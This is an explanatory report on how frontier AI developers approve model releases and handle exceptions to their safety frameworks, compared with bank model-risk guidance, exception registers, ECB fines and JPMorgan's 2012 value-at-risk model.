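# Exceptions and conditional approvals in frontier AI model releases

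## How a frontier model is approved for release, and what counts as an exception

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new ones for abilities that could help someone cause harm on a very large scale, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking critical computer systems. Each of the three has written and published its own rules on what it must do if the tests find such an ability. The companies also run most of the tests and decide whether to release the model.

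Sometimes a company releases a frontier model with part of this review unfinished. Banks face a similar problem with the statistical models they use to measure risk. When a bank uses a model before it has passed an independent check, called validation, it treats that use as an exception that somebody has to justify, limit and close.

### From training to launch

Training starts with a long run on a very large body of data. In shorter rounds that follow, called post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse some requests. The developer saves copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and one product name can cover many of them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts checkpoints and versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. Two such checkpoints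 may still differ a good deal in what they can do, so a test result strictly holds only for the checkpoint tested.

Capability tests come next, though they partly overlap with the previous step. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have a dangerous ability. If it is still unclear whether the model has the ability, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", which may include expert attempts to draw out the ability, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. To measure what a skilled attacker could get out of the model, testers use a variant that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available tools. Even then, OpenAI treats one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because techniques for drawing them out keep improving.

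Google DeepMind runs a full capability assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it first checks whether the model's capabilities have grown, and repeats the full assessment only if it believes the growth could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

Some testing involves people outside the company. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external "red teamers", people who try to make a model misbehave, as it reported for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. For several months they had access to snapshots from different stages of training, with safeguards at different stages of development, so at least some of what they tested was not quite what the public got. External testing is less of a fixed step than internal testing. OpenAI commits to independent evaluation of a model's capabilities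 only where it decides a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies.

The developer then chooses safeguards to match what the tests found. It can train the model to refuse, add filters that block dangerous requests or answers, monitor accounts and restrict access. It also has to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report, which covers how harm could occur, how well each safeguard works, what risk remains and where the information is weak. Google DeepMind makes a similar assessment of the remaining risk. For its more serious capability levels, it adds a safety case, a written argument that the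 risk is now acceptable, which others can assess.

On this basis, the company decides whether to release the model. If it does, it also publishes a system card (Google calls it a model card), which reports on the tests, risks and safeguards. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the EU. In it, OpenAI states that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. It also commits to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

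Real releases are less orderly than this sequence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Employees may therefore use a model for practical work well before anyone decides on a public launch. OpenAI has held some models back, including GPT-6.1 Astra, which it says needed more time to meet its safety standards.

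### How a safety framework ties test results to safeguards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level of capability requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with such a policy in December 2025. Nine of them had set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has to strengthen its safeguards. Nine had set conditions for halting a release, and eight had set conditions for halting development.

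The basic approval rule is a conditional promise that if a model has a certain capability, the company will not release it until specified safeguards are in place. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks if, among other things, it can automate a whole attack against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have strong security controls, safeguards against misuse before any outside release, and safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before large-scale use by its own staff. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

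OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level on 1 September 2026. The 2025 framework required staff to halt further development of such a model until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had such a model, but it was still preparing the next version two weeks before the announcement, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). When the rules and the model change in the same month, it is harder to establish which steps the rules required on a given day.

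Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. In April 2026 it added a lower tier, tracked capability levels, for significant but not severe harm. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels. When a model crosses an alert threshold, the company must assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan.

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version matched capability levels with required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It added Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which contain detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports,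 which quantify risk across all the models Anthropic has deployed (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.3 followed in May and changed how the company updates its account of the risks of individual models between regular reports.

### Who takes the decision

At OpenAI, an internal body of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. "OpenAI Leadership" makes the decision and can approve or reject the group's recommendations, while the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. In its November 2026 post, OpenAI described the group's role more loosely, saying that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. That wording also covers the research and internal stages, so it does not necessarily mean that the group has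 lost its role in public releases.

Google DeepMind releases a model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, but it does not explain who makes up that function. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, calls the new governance section "thin" and criticises the reliance on internal judgement. The criticism seems fair, because an outsider cannot tell from the framework whether the person who accepts the risk is a safety specialist or the head of the product.

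Anthropic used to be the most specific of the three. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied until February 2026, staff wrote a report on a model's capabilities with recommendations on deployment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision on whether the model was far enough below the thresholds. On the page that logs later versions, Anthropic does not state whether the same two people still decide, but it does describe a larger role for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company. Since April 2026, the trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. These changes do not give the trust the power to stop a launch.

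### Exceptions and conditional approvals

An exception is a decision to proceed without completing a step required by the organisation's own rules or by law. A conditional approval allows the organisation to proceed, subject to stated limits or to work being finished by a stated date. A decision can be both, as when a company approves a launch without a required test on condition that staff run the test within thirty days.

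Many conditional approvals involve no exception. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported. This is staged access, and nothing in the article suggests that OpenAI skipped a required step. Under a footnote in Google DeepMind's framework, the company may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the remaining risk. Because the rules allow this omission, it is not an exception under the definition above.

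Whether something counts as an exception therefore depends largely on how definite the rule is. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late. It could call this a lapse because its policy set an interval of three months. If OpenAI releases a model without an independent evaluation of its capabilities, that is harder to call a lapse, because the commitment applies only "when available and feasible". A developer with vague rules will have few exceptions, so a low count is not evidence of careful review.

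### Four kinds of gap

Suppose that a developer called Northfell is about to release a model called N5. Both are invented, and so are the examples that follow.

A developer may have the evidence at launch but not publish it until later. Northfell finishes every test in March, launches N5 on 2 April and publishes the system card on 20 May. For seven weeks, nobody outside the company can check what the tests found. This is an exception if Northfell's framework or a law requires the card at launch.

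In another case, the evidence comes from an earlier version of the model. Northfell runs its cyber tests on a checkpoint from 1 March, trains the model for two more weeks to improve its programming skills, and releases the result without repeating the tests. The old results may still hold, but better programming skills could well raise the model's cyber score.

Evidence can also be inconclusive even when no test has been skipped. Under Northfell's framework, a score of 60 on a set of laboratory questions suggests that a model has reached the biology threshold. N5 scores 57 on one run and 63 on the next, and the experts who read its answers disagree. If Northfell treats N5 as below the threshold, it is assuming something it has not shown. It could instead apply the stricter safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

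Finally, a safeguard may be missing. N5 is clearly above the biology threshold, and the framework requires a filter on every kind of request. The filter works on text but not yet on uploaded images. Northfell launches with image uploads switched on and plans to extend the filter by June. Until then, it needs a compensating control, a measure that reduces the risk in the meantime, such as switching image uploads off. More testing would not replace the missing safeguard, because Northfell already knows what the model can do.

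### Not done, not published, or overridden

If a system card contains no result for a test, the developer may never have run it, may have run it and left the result out, or may have run it, disliked the result and released the model anyway. Readers often conclude that the developer never ran the test.

If Northfell did not run the cyber test, nobody knows what it would show, and the remedy is to run it. If Northfell ran the test but did not publish the result, only the company knows it. N5 may be perfectly safe in that case, and publishing would take little effort. In an override, the test indicated a need for stronger safeguards or a delay, and somebody with authority released the model anyway. The remedy then is to review that decision and the reasons for it rather than run the test again.

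These are hard to tell apart from outside, and a public record may not help much. Google DeepMind's list of its model cards, *Model cards*, has a single date column for "published or updated". The date for Gemini 4 Argon is 13 October 2026, but a reader cannot tell from it when the card first appeared.

Overrides are also hard to define. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment", rather than a score alone, to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which includes an assessment of how sound the test was. If a model scores above the threshold and experts then find that the test was faulty, setting the score aside is part of the process. The framework also lets leadership reject the advisory group's recommendation. An override is therefore an exception only when the company goes ahead without a safeguard or other step that the rules required. Telling a sound judgement from a convenient one usually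 requires reasons written down at the time. OpenAI commits to documenting the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and to publishing its reasons for major deployments, with redactions where it thinks them necessary.

### Why an unrecorded exception is harder to correct

If nobody records an exception, nobody is responsible for it and it has no end date. When the people who agreed to it change jobs, their successors have no reason to look for an unmet requirement.

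It also spreads, because developers build each review on earlier ones. OpenAI notes that most deployments may need few new safeguards beyond those already in place, and that a model adapted from one previously found to be below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have grown significantly. Both practices save work and are reasonable if the earlier finding was sound. But if nobody noted that Northfell never repeated the cyber tests on N5, the team behind N5.1 could compare its model with N5, see little difference and skip the tests as well. Google DeepMind partly guards against this by comparing a new version with the last checkpoint that went through a full assessment, though this works only if its records correctly show which checkpoint that was.

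A record lets a developer identify where it fell short of its policy, as Anthropic did in its October 2024 review. Besides the three-day delay, Anthropic listed three shortfalls in its first year under the policy. It had replaced some of the specified test tasks without updating the policy, which could be read as requiring an update. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. By Anthropic's own assessment, all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

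After the lapse involving missing techniques, Anthropic began to track such gaps systematically. In the other three cases it changed the text of the policy, and the interval between evaluations went from three months to six. A sceptic could object that the company mostly adjusted the rules to fit what it had done. Anthropic says the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests. Outsiders can debate this because Anthropic published the list of lapses.

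## What bank guidance says about using a model before it is validated

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, value what they own and work out how much capital they need. A wrong or misused model can lead to bad loans and misstated accounts. Supervisors call this danger model risk, and validation is the main check on it.

The current US guidance is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. The three supervisors expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

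### Early use under the 2026 guidance

A bank generally validates a model before first using it. The agencies accept that some circumstances may force a bank to use a model sooner, and give an urgent business need as their only example. In such cases, they expect the bank to pay more attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it, tell the relevant people about those limitations, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on the model's use and closer monitoring.

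Suppose a flood hits a region and a bank wants to offer emergency loans there within two weeks, but its new model for predicting which borrowers will default needs two months of validation. Most people would call this need urgent. A bank that only wanted to launch a product before a rival could also claim urgency, and the guidance doesn't seem to prevent this, since the agencies don't define the term or say who should judge whether a need is urgent.

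The advice to pay attention to limitations is hard to apply before validation, because much of the purpose of validation is to find them. Until then, the bank relies mostly on its developers' own tests, which can be quite good. Developers may test the model on data they did not use to build it, or on data from a different period, and in the flood example they may already know that their data contains few flooded businesses. But they are less likely to catch a mistake in their own reasoning, so the bank has to allow for faults that nobody has found yet.

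Telling people about a model's limitations helps only if they can act on the information. A loan officer who learns that the model's training data included hardly any flooded businesses can check their applications by hand, but he can do little if he is told only that the model is "not yet validated." The agencies leave each bank to decide who needs to know.

The agencies offer limits and closer monitoring as alternatives, so a bank may choose monitoring alone. A $20 million cap on the bank's flood lending would limit its losses whatever is wrong with the model. Monitoring reveals a fault only after the model has produced results, and borrowers may take a year or more to default. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and OCC guidance that SR 26-2 replaced, recommended "early warning" measures for models that forecast far ahead. For the flood loans, the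 bank could watch for missed first payments.

The guidance sets no deadline for finishing the validation and does not specify who must approve using the model before then. Elsewhere it mentions that good documentation helps a bank track exceptions. The wording implies that the bank will eventually complete the validation, but a bank could follow this part of the guidance closely and still be running the model unvalidated three years later.

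AI developers use similar controls when they release a model to a few customers or monitor accounts. But a bank usually runs its models itself, so it can cap its lending with an internal instruction. It also bears much of the loss if a model is wrong. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that model risk is "ultimately borne by the bank as a whole". A frontier AI developer hands its model to outsiders, and the harms it tests for, such as a biological attack, would fall mainly on people who are not its customers. Early use that is reasonable for a lending model may well be unreasonable for an AI model close to a capability threshold.

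### What changed from the 2011 guidance

SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC, said that if validation revealed significant deficiencies in a model, the bank should not use the model until it had resolved them, or should use it only under "very tight constraints". If the problems were too severe to fix within the model's framework, the bank should reject the model.

SR 26-2 does not include an instruction to ban a bad model. A bank can still ban one, but its validators can no longer cite the supervisors' guidance as telling it to do so. The agencies now expect validation to clarify how a bank may appropriately use a model and whether the model needs corrective action. They say that banks "generally consider" changing a model when its performance departs meaningfully from expectations.

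SR 11-7 also said that if scarce data or other limitations prevented a bank from doing the necessary validation checks before using a model, the bank should document this, tell users and senior management, and offset the uncertainty with compensating controls. The staff who control model risk could also grant temporary exceptions to normal validation procedures, but this power should be subject to controls, such as a timeline for completing the validation and limits on the model's use. Internal auditors should test whether validations happened on time and whether the controls on each model accounted for any weakness in its validation.

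The agencies no longer suggest a timeline for validating a model that a bank is already using, and this is probably the biggest loss in the guidance. A lack of data can make validation impossible for years, but a bank with an urgent business need could validate the model and chooses not to wait. There is little reason for that second kind of exception to stay open, and an end date would place almost no burden on the bank.

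The new guidance states the permission itself more clearly than SR 11-7, which spread its position across separate sections on validation and on staff roles. The new guidance gives the normal practice, the reason for departing from it and the expected controls in three consecutive sentences, and the agencies acknowledge that business pressure is sometimes the reason.

The agencies also relaxed their position on who should validate a model. In 2011 they generally wanted validators who had not built the model and had no stake in the result. They now write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the old and new guidance by the law firm Orrick, calls this a notable shift. The agencies still want the people who challenge a model to be independent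 enough to stay objective.

There was a case for loosening the guidance. According to Davis Polk, another law firm, examiners had long treated SR 11-7 as if it had the force of law, and many people thought it both too prescriptive and unclear in key areas. Orrick adds that the problem was worst at community banks, which are small and local. Law firms that advise banks are likely to sympathise with such complaints, but the complaints have some official support. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency had to clarify in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

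### No penalty for non-compliance, and no coverage of generative AI

The agencies state that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) qualifies this by saying that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. That wording is consistent with a footnote in the guidance, under which the agencies may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

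An examiner who finds the bank using the flood-lending model without validation therefore cannot object simply because the bank told nobody and set no limits. She would have to show that the bank broke a law or that its conduct was unsafe or unsound. That would presumably be easier if the bank had relied on the model to lend so much that it endangered its capital. The agencies give no examples of conduct that would justify an objection, and the guidance does not specify what action they would take.

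In another footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should rely on their general risk management to choose controls for them. The guidance still covers traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI. In April the OCC said that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

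The exclusion covers today's frontier models, so the passage on early use does not apply when a US bank uses one to draft credit assessments. The guidance does not apply to the model's developer in any case, because the supervisors wrote it for banks.

### Exceptions in the UK and Canada

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) asks for more in its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), also known as SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks and some other firms that have permission to calculate their capital with their own models, but it covers all the models these firms use. The PRA had updated the statement by August 2026, so the current wording may differ from the 2023 version.

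Under the 2023 version, a firm should decide in advance which exceptions it would allow for its material models, and approve procedures for handling them. Exceptions include using a model without validation or approval, using it outside its intended purpose, and continuing to use it when it persistently misses its performance targets. Exceptions for model use should be temporary, and senior managers should be told about them and support them. Setting the terms in advance is useful because people are more likely to agree to a bad exception when a launch depends on it.

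The firm should also apply a post-model adjustment, a change to the model's output that allows for its weaknesses. With an unvalidated lending model, for example, it might raise every predicted loss by a fifth. Such an adjustment can give false comfort. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that choosing an extreme value from a model's range of predictions may not be cautious if that range is wrong. The Prudential Regulation Authority partly addresses this by expecting an independent review of every adjustment. It also wants firms to set triggers for validation and repair if they rely on an adjustment for too long.

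If validation finds significant deficiencies, the firm should consider allowing the model only under strict controls or prohibiting it for certain purposes. The board should set measures for exceptions as part of its statement of how much model risk it will accept. One or more identified senior managers hold overall responsibility for the system, and their formal job descriptions must include that responsibility. Google DeepMind, by contrast, attributes the decision to accept a model's remaining risk to an unnamed "governance function".

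*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has a wider scope. It covers AI and takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. When consultation respondents asked what OSFI would expect for generative AI, it replied that its principles do not vary with the type of algorithm.

OSFI's guideline allows an institution to approve a model despite known weaknesses if it has compensating measures in place or if the people involved justify using it. Read literally, the guideline requires no compensating measures when there is a justification. OSFI offsets this somewhat by tying the level of authority needed for approval to the model's risk rating, so a weak justification for a high-risk model would at least have to convince somebody senior.

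OSFI was stricter about updates to models from outside suppliers. Respondents wanted a grace period that would let them deploy an update first and validate it afterwards, because they may have little control over such models. OSFI declined to add one, but pointed out that an institution may still have an exceptions policy and use a model for "limited and specific applications" before validation is complete. Under such a policy, a Canadian bank that uses an outside developer's frontier AI model would have to limit an unvalidated update to particular uses, rather than deploy it across the whole bank as a grace period could have allowed.

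### Models that need permission first

SR 26-2, SS1/23 and E-23 all let the bank decide whether to use a model before it is validated. For models used to calculate a bank's minimum capital, however, supervisors in the UK and the euro area make that decision.

Capital is the funding that absorbs a bank's losses. The minimum a bank must hold depends on its risk-weighted assets, which are its assets adjusted for risk. A bank can calculate these with a standard method set by regulators or, if it has permission, with its own internal models. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) gives this permission, then investigates and monitors the models to check that the bank still meets the requirements.

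A firmer rule makes sense for these models because the bank can gain from an error. If its model underestimates risk, the bank needs less capital and looks stronger than it is. The bank may not start using one without approval, even if the business need is urgent. Supervisors can insist on this partly because a bank that is refused can keep operating with the standard method, though it may have to hold more capital. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer that had to keep selling its previous model until an outside body approved the new one.

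### What has happened to banks that broke the terms

The German bank Landesbank Hessen-Thüringen (Helaba) changed its internal models for market risk without the ECB's prior consent, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB imposes one of its biggest fine to date*. The bank also disregarded an increase in price fluctuations, so it calculated lower risk-weighted assets than it would have with the original model. It reported figures that were too low for three consecutive quarters in 2020. The ECB judged the breach intentional and fined the bank €6.825 million, according to the Debrecen Sun's *ECB sanctions Landesbank Hessen-Thüringen Girozentrale for misreporting capital needs*.

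The ECB also penalises banks that fail to meet the conditions attached to a permission. In June 2021 the Belgian bank Belfius asked to modify its outdated credit risk models. The ECB agreed but required it to implement the changes by January 2024. Belfius missed that deadline and also failed to submit an audit report testing and validating the new models in time, according to Finadium's *ECB fines Belgian bank €6.9mn for internal models breach*. SR 26-2 sets no such deadline, so a similar delay would not count as a lapse under it.

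Three Baltic banks in the SEB group lacked a compensating control for some of their models. The ECB had told them to develop a way of calculating a margin of conservatism, an extra allowance for uncertainty, but they failed to take adequate measures for 26 months, even though the ECB had given them additional time. Finadium's *ECB fines SEB Baltics €1.2mn for internal models breach* reports fines of €340,000 to €490,000 per bank.

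A bank that needs permission to use a model may still keep using it after learning that it is faulty. Finadium's *ECB fines BNPP Fortis €10.4mn for reporting miscalculated RWA* describes how BNP Paribas Fortis understated its risk-weighted assets for 31 consecutive quarters between 2014 and 2021. The assets came from a Belgian subsidiary's factoring business, which provides finance against customers' unpaid invoices. The bank kept relying on its models even though it had itself identified severe deficiencies that made them almost certain to break the capital rules. A permission system therefore also needs good monitoring after approval.

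A bank can also break the terms of its supervisor's approval by not using the approved model. In June, the ECB (2026) fined Banque Internationale à Luxembourg €3.255 million for intentionally failing to apply its approved models for calculating expected loss. Because it didn't apply them, the bank overstated its capital for three consecutive quarters.

These fines are small for large banks, which may well worry more about losing the use of a model. In another penalty case, the ECB had required a bank to apply floors, or minimum values, when using some of its internal models. The bank no longer uses those models for the assets concerned.

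## How a bank exception register works

A bank records its exceptions in an exception register. Each entry lists the model, the person responsible for it, the reason for the exception and the date permission ends.

The Federal Reserve mentions the tracking of exceptions only in passing in SR 26-2. It gave more detail in SR 15-18, its guidance on capital planning, in which a bank works out whether it would have enough capital to survive a severe recession. The Federal Reserve (2015) originally addressed SR 15-18 to a wider group of large banks, but narrowed it in January 2021 to the US banks whose failure would do the most damage to the global financial system. The guidance appears to be still in force, since its page carried no notice of a replacement as of July 2026. It refers banks to SR 11-7, which lapsed in April, for the details of validation, but its advice on using a model before validation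 does not depend on SR 11-7.

In August 2013 the Federal Reserve published a review of capital planning at large banks, which set out its expectations and the range of practice at the time. SR 15-18 "largely consolidates" that review and several other documents. The review is not on the list of documents that SR 15-18 supersedes, so the review's formal status is unclear, but a bank looking for current expectations would start with SR 15-18.

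Most of the useful guidance in SR 15-18 covers the controls a bank should apply to a doubtful model. Under the Federal Reserve's *Appendix D*, for example, a bank should use conservative assumptions where uncertainty is high and provide stronger support for assumptions that benefit it. The main text has only two sentences on exceptions to policy, and neither mentions a time limit. They say that a bank should have an established process for exceptions, and that the seniority of the approver should depend on how serious the exception is.

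### One entry, from request to closure

Tarn Bank is invented, as are its model, its figures and its deadlines.

On 27 February 2026, Tarn buys $400 million of car loans from another lender. It has to estimate the losses on them for its accounts at 31 March, and its existing models do not cover car loans. The lending team has built a new credit-loss model, T-12, but the validators cannot finish checking it before June. On 2 March the head of car lending asks for an exception. By 20 March the entry looks like this:

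| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 2026-014 |
| Missing step | Validation before first use |
| Owner | Head of car lending |
| Reason | Loss estimate due for the accounts at 31 March; validators need until mid-June |
| Approver | Chief risk officer |
| Limits | Purchased loans only; no use in pricing new loans |
| Compensating controls | $2.4 million added to predicted losses; monthly comparison of predicted and actual missed payments |
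| Expiry | 30 June 2026 |
| Evidence for closure | Signed validation report; proof that the bank is using the version the validators checked |
| Renewals | None |

The reason given for an exception has to be specific enough to challenge. "Business need" is too vague because it would fit almost any request. Tarn's entry gives a fixed date and the reason the validators cannot meet it, so the chief risk officer can ask whether a cruder estimate would do for one quarter.

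Before she decides, the validators do a short review. The Federal Reserve accepts in SR 15-18 that banks cannot fully validate every capital-planning model before using it, but it expects them to check first that the model is conceptually sound, meaning that its method suits its purpose. A bank that cannot do even this should tell the people who use the results and consider compensating controls. T-12 is an accounting model, but Tarn follows the same practice. By 13 March the validators have concluded that the method is reasonable. They have also noticed that the developers built T-12 on new-car loans, while 30% of the purchased loans are for used cars.

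At Tarn, the head of car lending cannot approve his own request. The head of model risk can approve minor exceptions, but this one affects the published accounts, so it goes to the chief risk officer, who approves it on 20 March.

The $2.4 million is a conservative adjustment, much like the post-model adjustments that the PRA expects in Britain. T-12 predicts that the bank will lose 2% of the whole portfolio, or $8 million. Of that, $5.6 million comes from the $280 million of new-car loans and $2.4 million from the $120 million of used-car loans. Summary figures from the seller suggest that used-car loans lose 1.5 to 2 times as much as new-car loans. Tarn takes the top of that range and doubles the used-car figure to $4.8 million, which raises the total by $2.4 million to $10.4 million.

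The Federal Reserve calls such adjustments overlays. It prefers overlays that address an identified weakness, as Tarn's does, to a general "catch all" buffer on top of the bank's capital targets. Someone who did not set the overlay should challenge it before the bank applies it, and senior managers should see the results with and without it. If a committee saw only the $10.4 million, it might forget that almost a quarter of that amount rests on a rough guess about used cars.

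The seller then sends its detailed loss records late, and on 30 June the validators are still working. Tarn could stop using T-12, switch to another method or ask for a renewal, but nobody does any of these in time, so the entry becomes overdue on 1 July. Under Tarn's rules, the lending team cannot apply an overdue model to any new purchase of loans, which gives the team a reason to care about the date. Before renewing the exception, the chief risk officer asks what caused the delay and looks at the monthly comparisons, which show more missed payments on used-car loans than T-12 predicted. On 8 July she renews it until 31 August, with the adjustment still in place.

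On 21 August the validators sign their report. They estimate the loss rate on used-car loans at 3.4%, compared with the 2% T-12 predicted and the 4% Tarn assumed. The developers correct the model, the validators check the corrected version, and the head of model risk closes the entry on 28 August. An informal email from the lending team saying that validation was nearly finished would not have been enough to close it.

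The corrected model predicts losses of $9.7 million on the original balances, so Tarn had set aside about $0.7 million too much. Without the adjustment, it would have set aside about $1.7 million too little. The adjustment worked because the bank had some idea of what was wrong, and it would not have helped with a fault nobody had suspected.

### What the risk committee reads

A large bank may have too many exceptions for its risk committee to read each one, so the committee gets a summary. Suppose that at the end of September Tarn reports 20 open exceptions with a median age of five months. Five (25%) are overdue, and the bank has renewed six at least once.

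The number of open exceptions is probably the least useful of these figures. It can rise because staff report exceptions more honestly, and it gives an exception for a minor spreadsheet the same weight as one for the bank's main capital model. The Federal Reserve expects senior managers to learn how many models have overlays, whether these include the more important models, and how far the overlays move the results in each direction. A similar breakdown would make sense for exceptions.

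An exception's age is more informative if the bank counts it from the first approval. The committee should also see the age of the oldest exception, because an average can hide it. If nine exceptions are one month old and one is 51 months old, the mean age is six months and the median is one month. A committee that saw only those two figures would have no reason to suspect that one exception had been open for more than four years.

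A bank can lower its share of overdue exceptions simply by renewing them. Tarn could renew all five of its overdue exceptions on the morning of the meeting and report that none was overdue, even though no validator had checked anything. The only sign would be a rise in the number of renewed exceptions, from six to as many as eleven, so the committee needs that figure too.

Long-running exceptions can also build up slowly at a bank that closes most of its exceptions on time. Suppose a bank grants five new exceptions every quarter, each for three months. When each batch expires, the bank closes four and renews the fifth, which it then keeps renewing every quarter. After a year it has four of these long-running exceptions, and after two years it has eight. It can truthfully report that it closes 80% of new exceptions on time and that none are overdue, but it has renewed the oldest one eight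 times and used the model it covers without validation for two years. If the register shows only the latest approval date, that exception never appears to be more than three months old.

Each of those renewals may have been sensible, since the validators were busy, the model seemed to work, and three more months seemed short. But no one ever asked the approver to accept two years of unvalidated use, and the approver might well have refused.

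A bank can make repeated renewals harder by sending each one to a more senior person and asking for evidence of progress. It could also tighten the limits each time, to give the owner a reason to finish the work. After two or three renewals, the bank should probably stop calling the exception temporary. It could then pay for the validation or stop using the model. If the data needed for validation will never exist, it could change the rule and restrict the model permanently.

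The Federal Reserve similarly says that a bank should rely less on overlays over time by fixing the underlying model, and that heavy use should prompt the bank to discuss whether it needs a better model. Internal auditors should also review how the bank identifies, tracks and fixes deficiencies. This review matters for a register because the people who keep it may also be responsible for the late validations.

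### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, made the trades. The case involved a conditional approval that nobody followed up on.

A task force of the bank's own managers reported on the losses in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations followed in March. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, called the task force's work an "inside job", noting that its views on the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched his own conclusions about himself. This is a good reason to be wary of how the task force assigned blame. Its account of the model is easier to trust because it embarrasses the bank and broadly matches the subcommittee's.

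The model calculated value at risk (VaR), which at JPMorgan was the daily loss that the bank expected not to exceed on 95% of days. In January 2012 the Chief Investment Office exceeded its VaR limit and helped push the whole bank over the bank-wide limit. Senior managers, including Dimon, agreed to raise the bank-wide limit from $125 million to $140 million until the end of the month. This was an exception with an expiry date, like those in a register.

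The investment office already had a new VaR model in development and expected it to show less risk. The bank's model reviewers approved it on 30 January, just before the higher limit expired. The new model cut the office's reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million, according to the subcommittee, which brought the office back within its limit without any reduction in its positions.

The task force found that the reviewers had required only limited back-testing, which compares a model's predictions with what happened. It also found some evidence that they had rushed under pressure from the investment office, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook operational flaws.

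Those flaws were visible at the time. Staff ran the model by copying and pasting data from one Excel spreadsheet to another. The reviewers called the process "error prone" and attached an action plan to their approval that required the investment office to automate the calculation at about the time the model came into use. The reviewers had no basis for thinking the office could do this. The office never automated the calculation, and neither the reviewers nor the office's risk staff checked whether it had.

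The spreadsheets contained at least one serious mistake. The formula for measuring how much a rate had moved divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. For a rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, it would give about 9% instead of about 18%. The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR, though it could not tell by how much. The model's designers had intended some of the fall in VaR.

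Meanwhile, the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later, according to the subcommittee. The portfolio lost $718 million in the first quarter. In April the bank reported that the investment office's VaR had averaged $67 million over that quarter.

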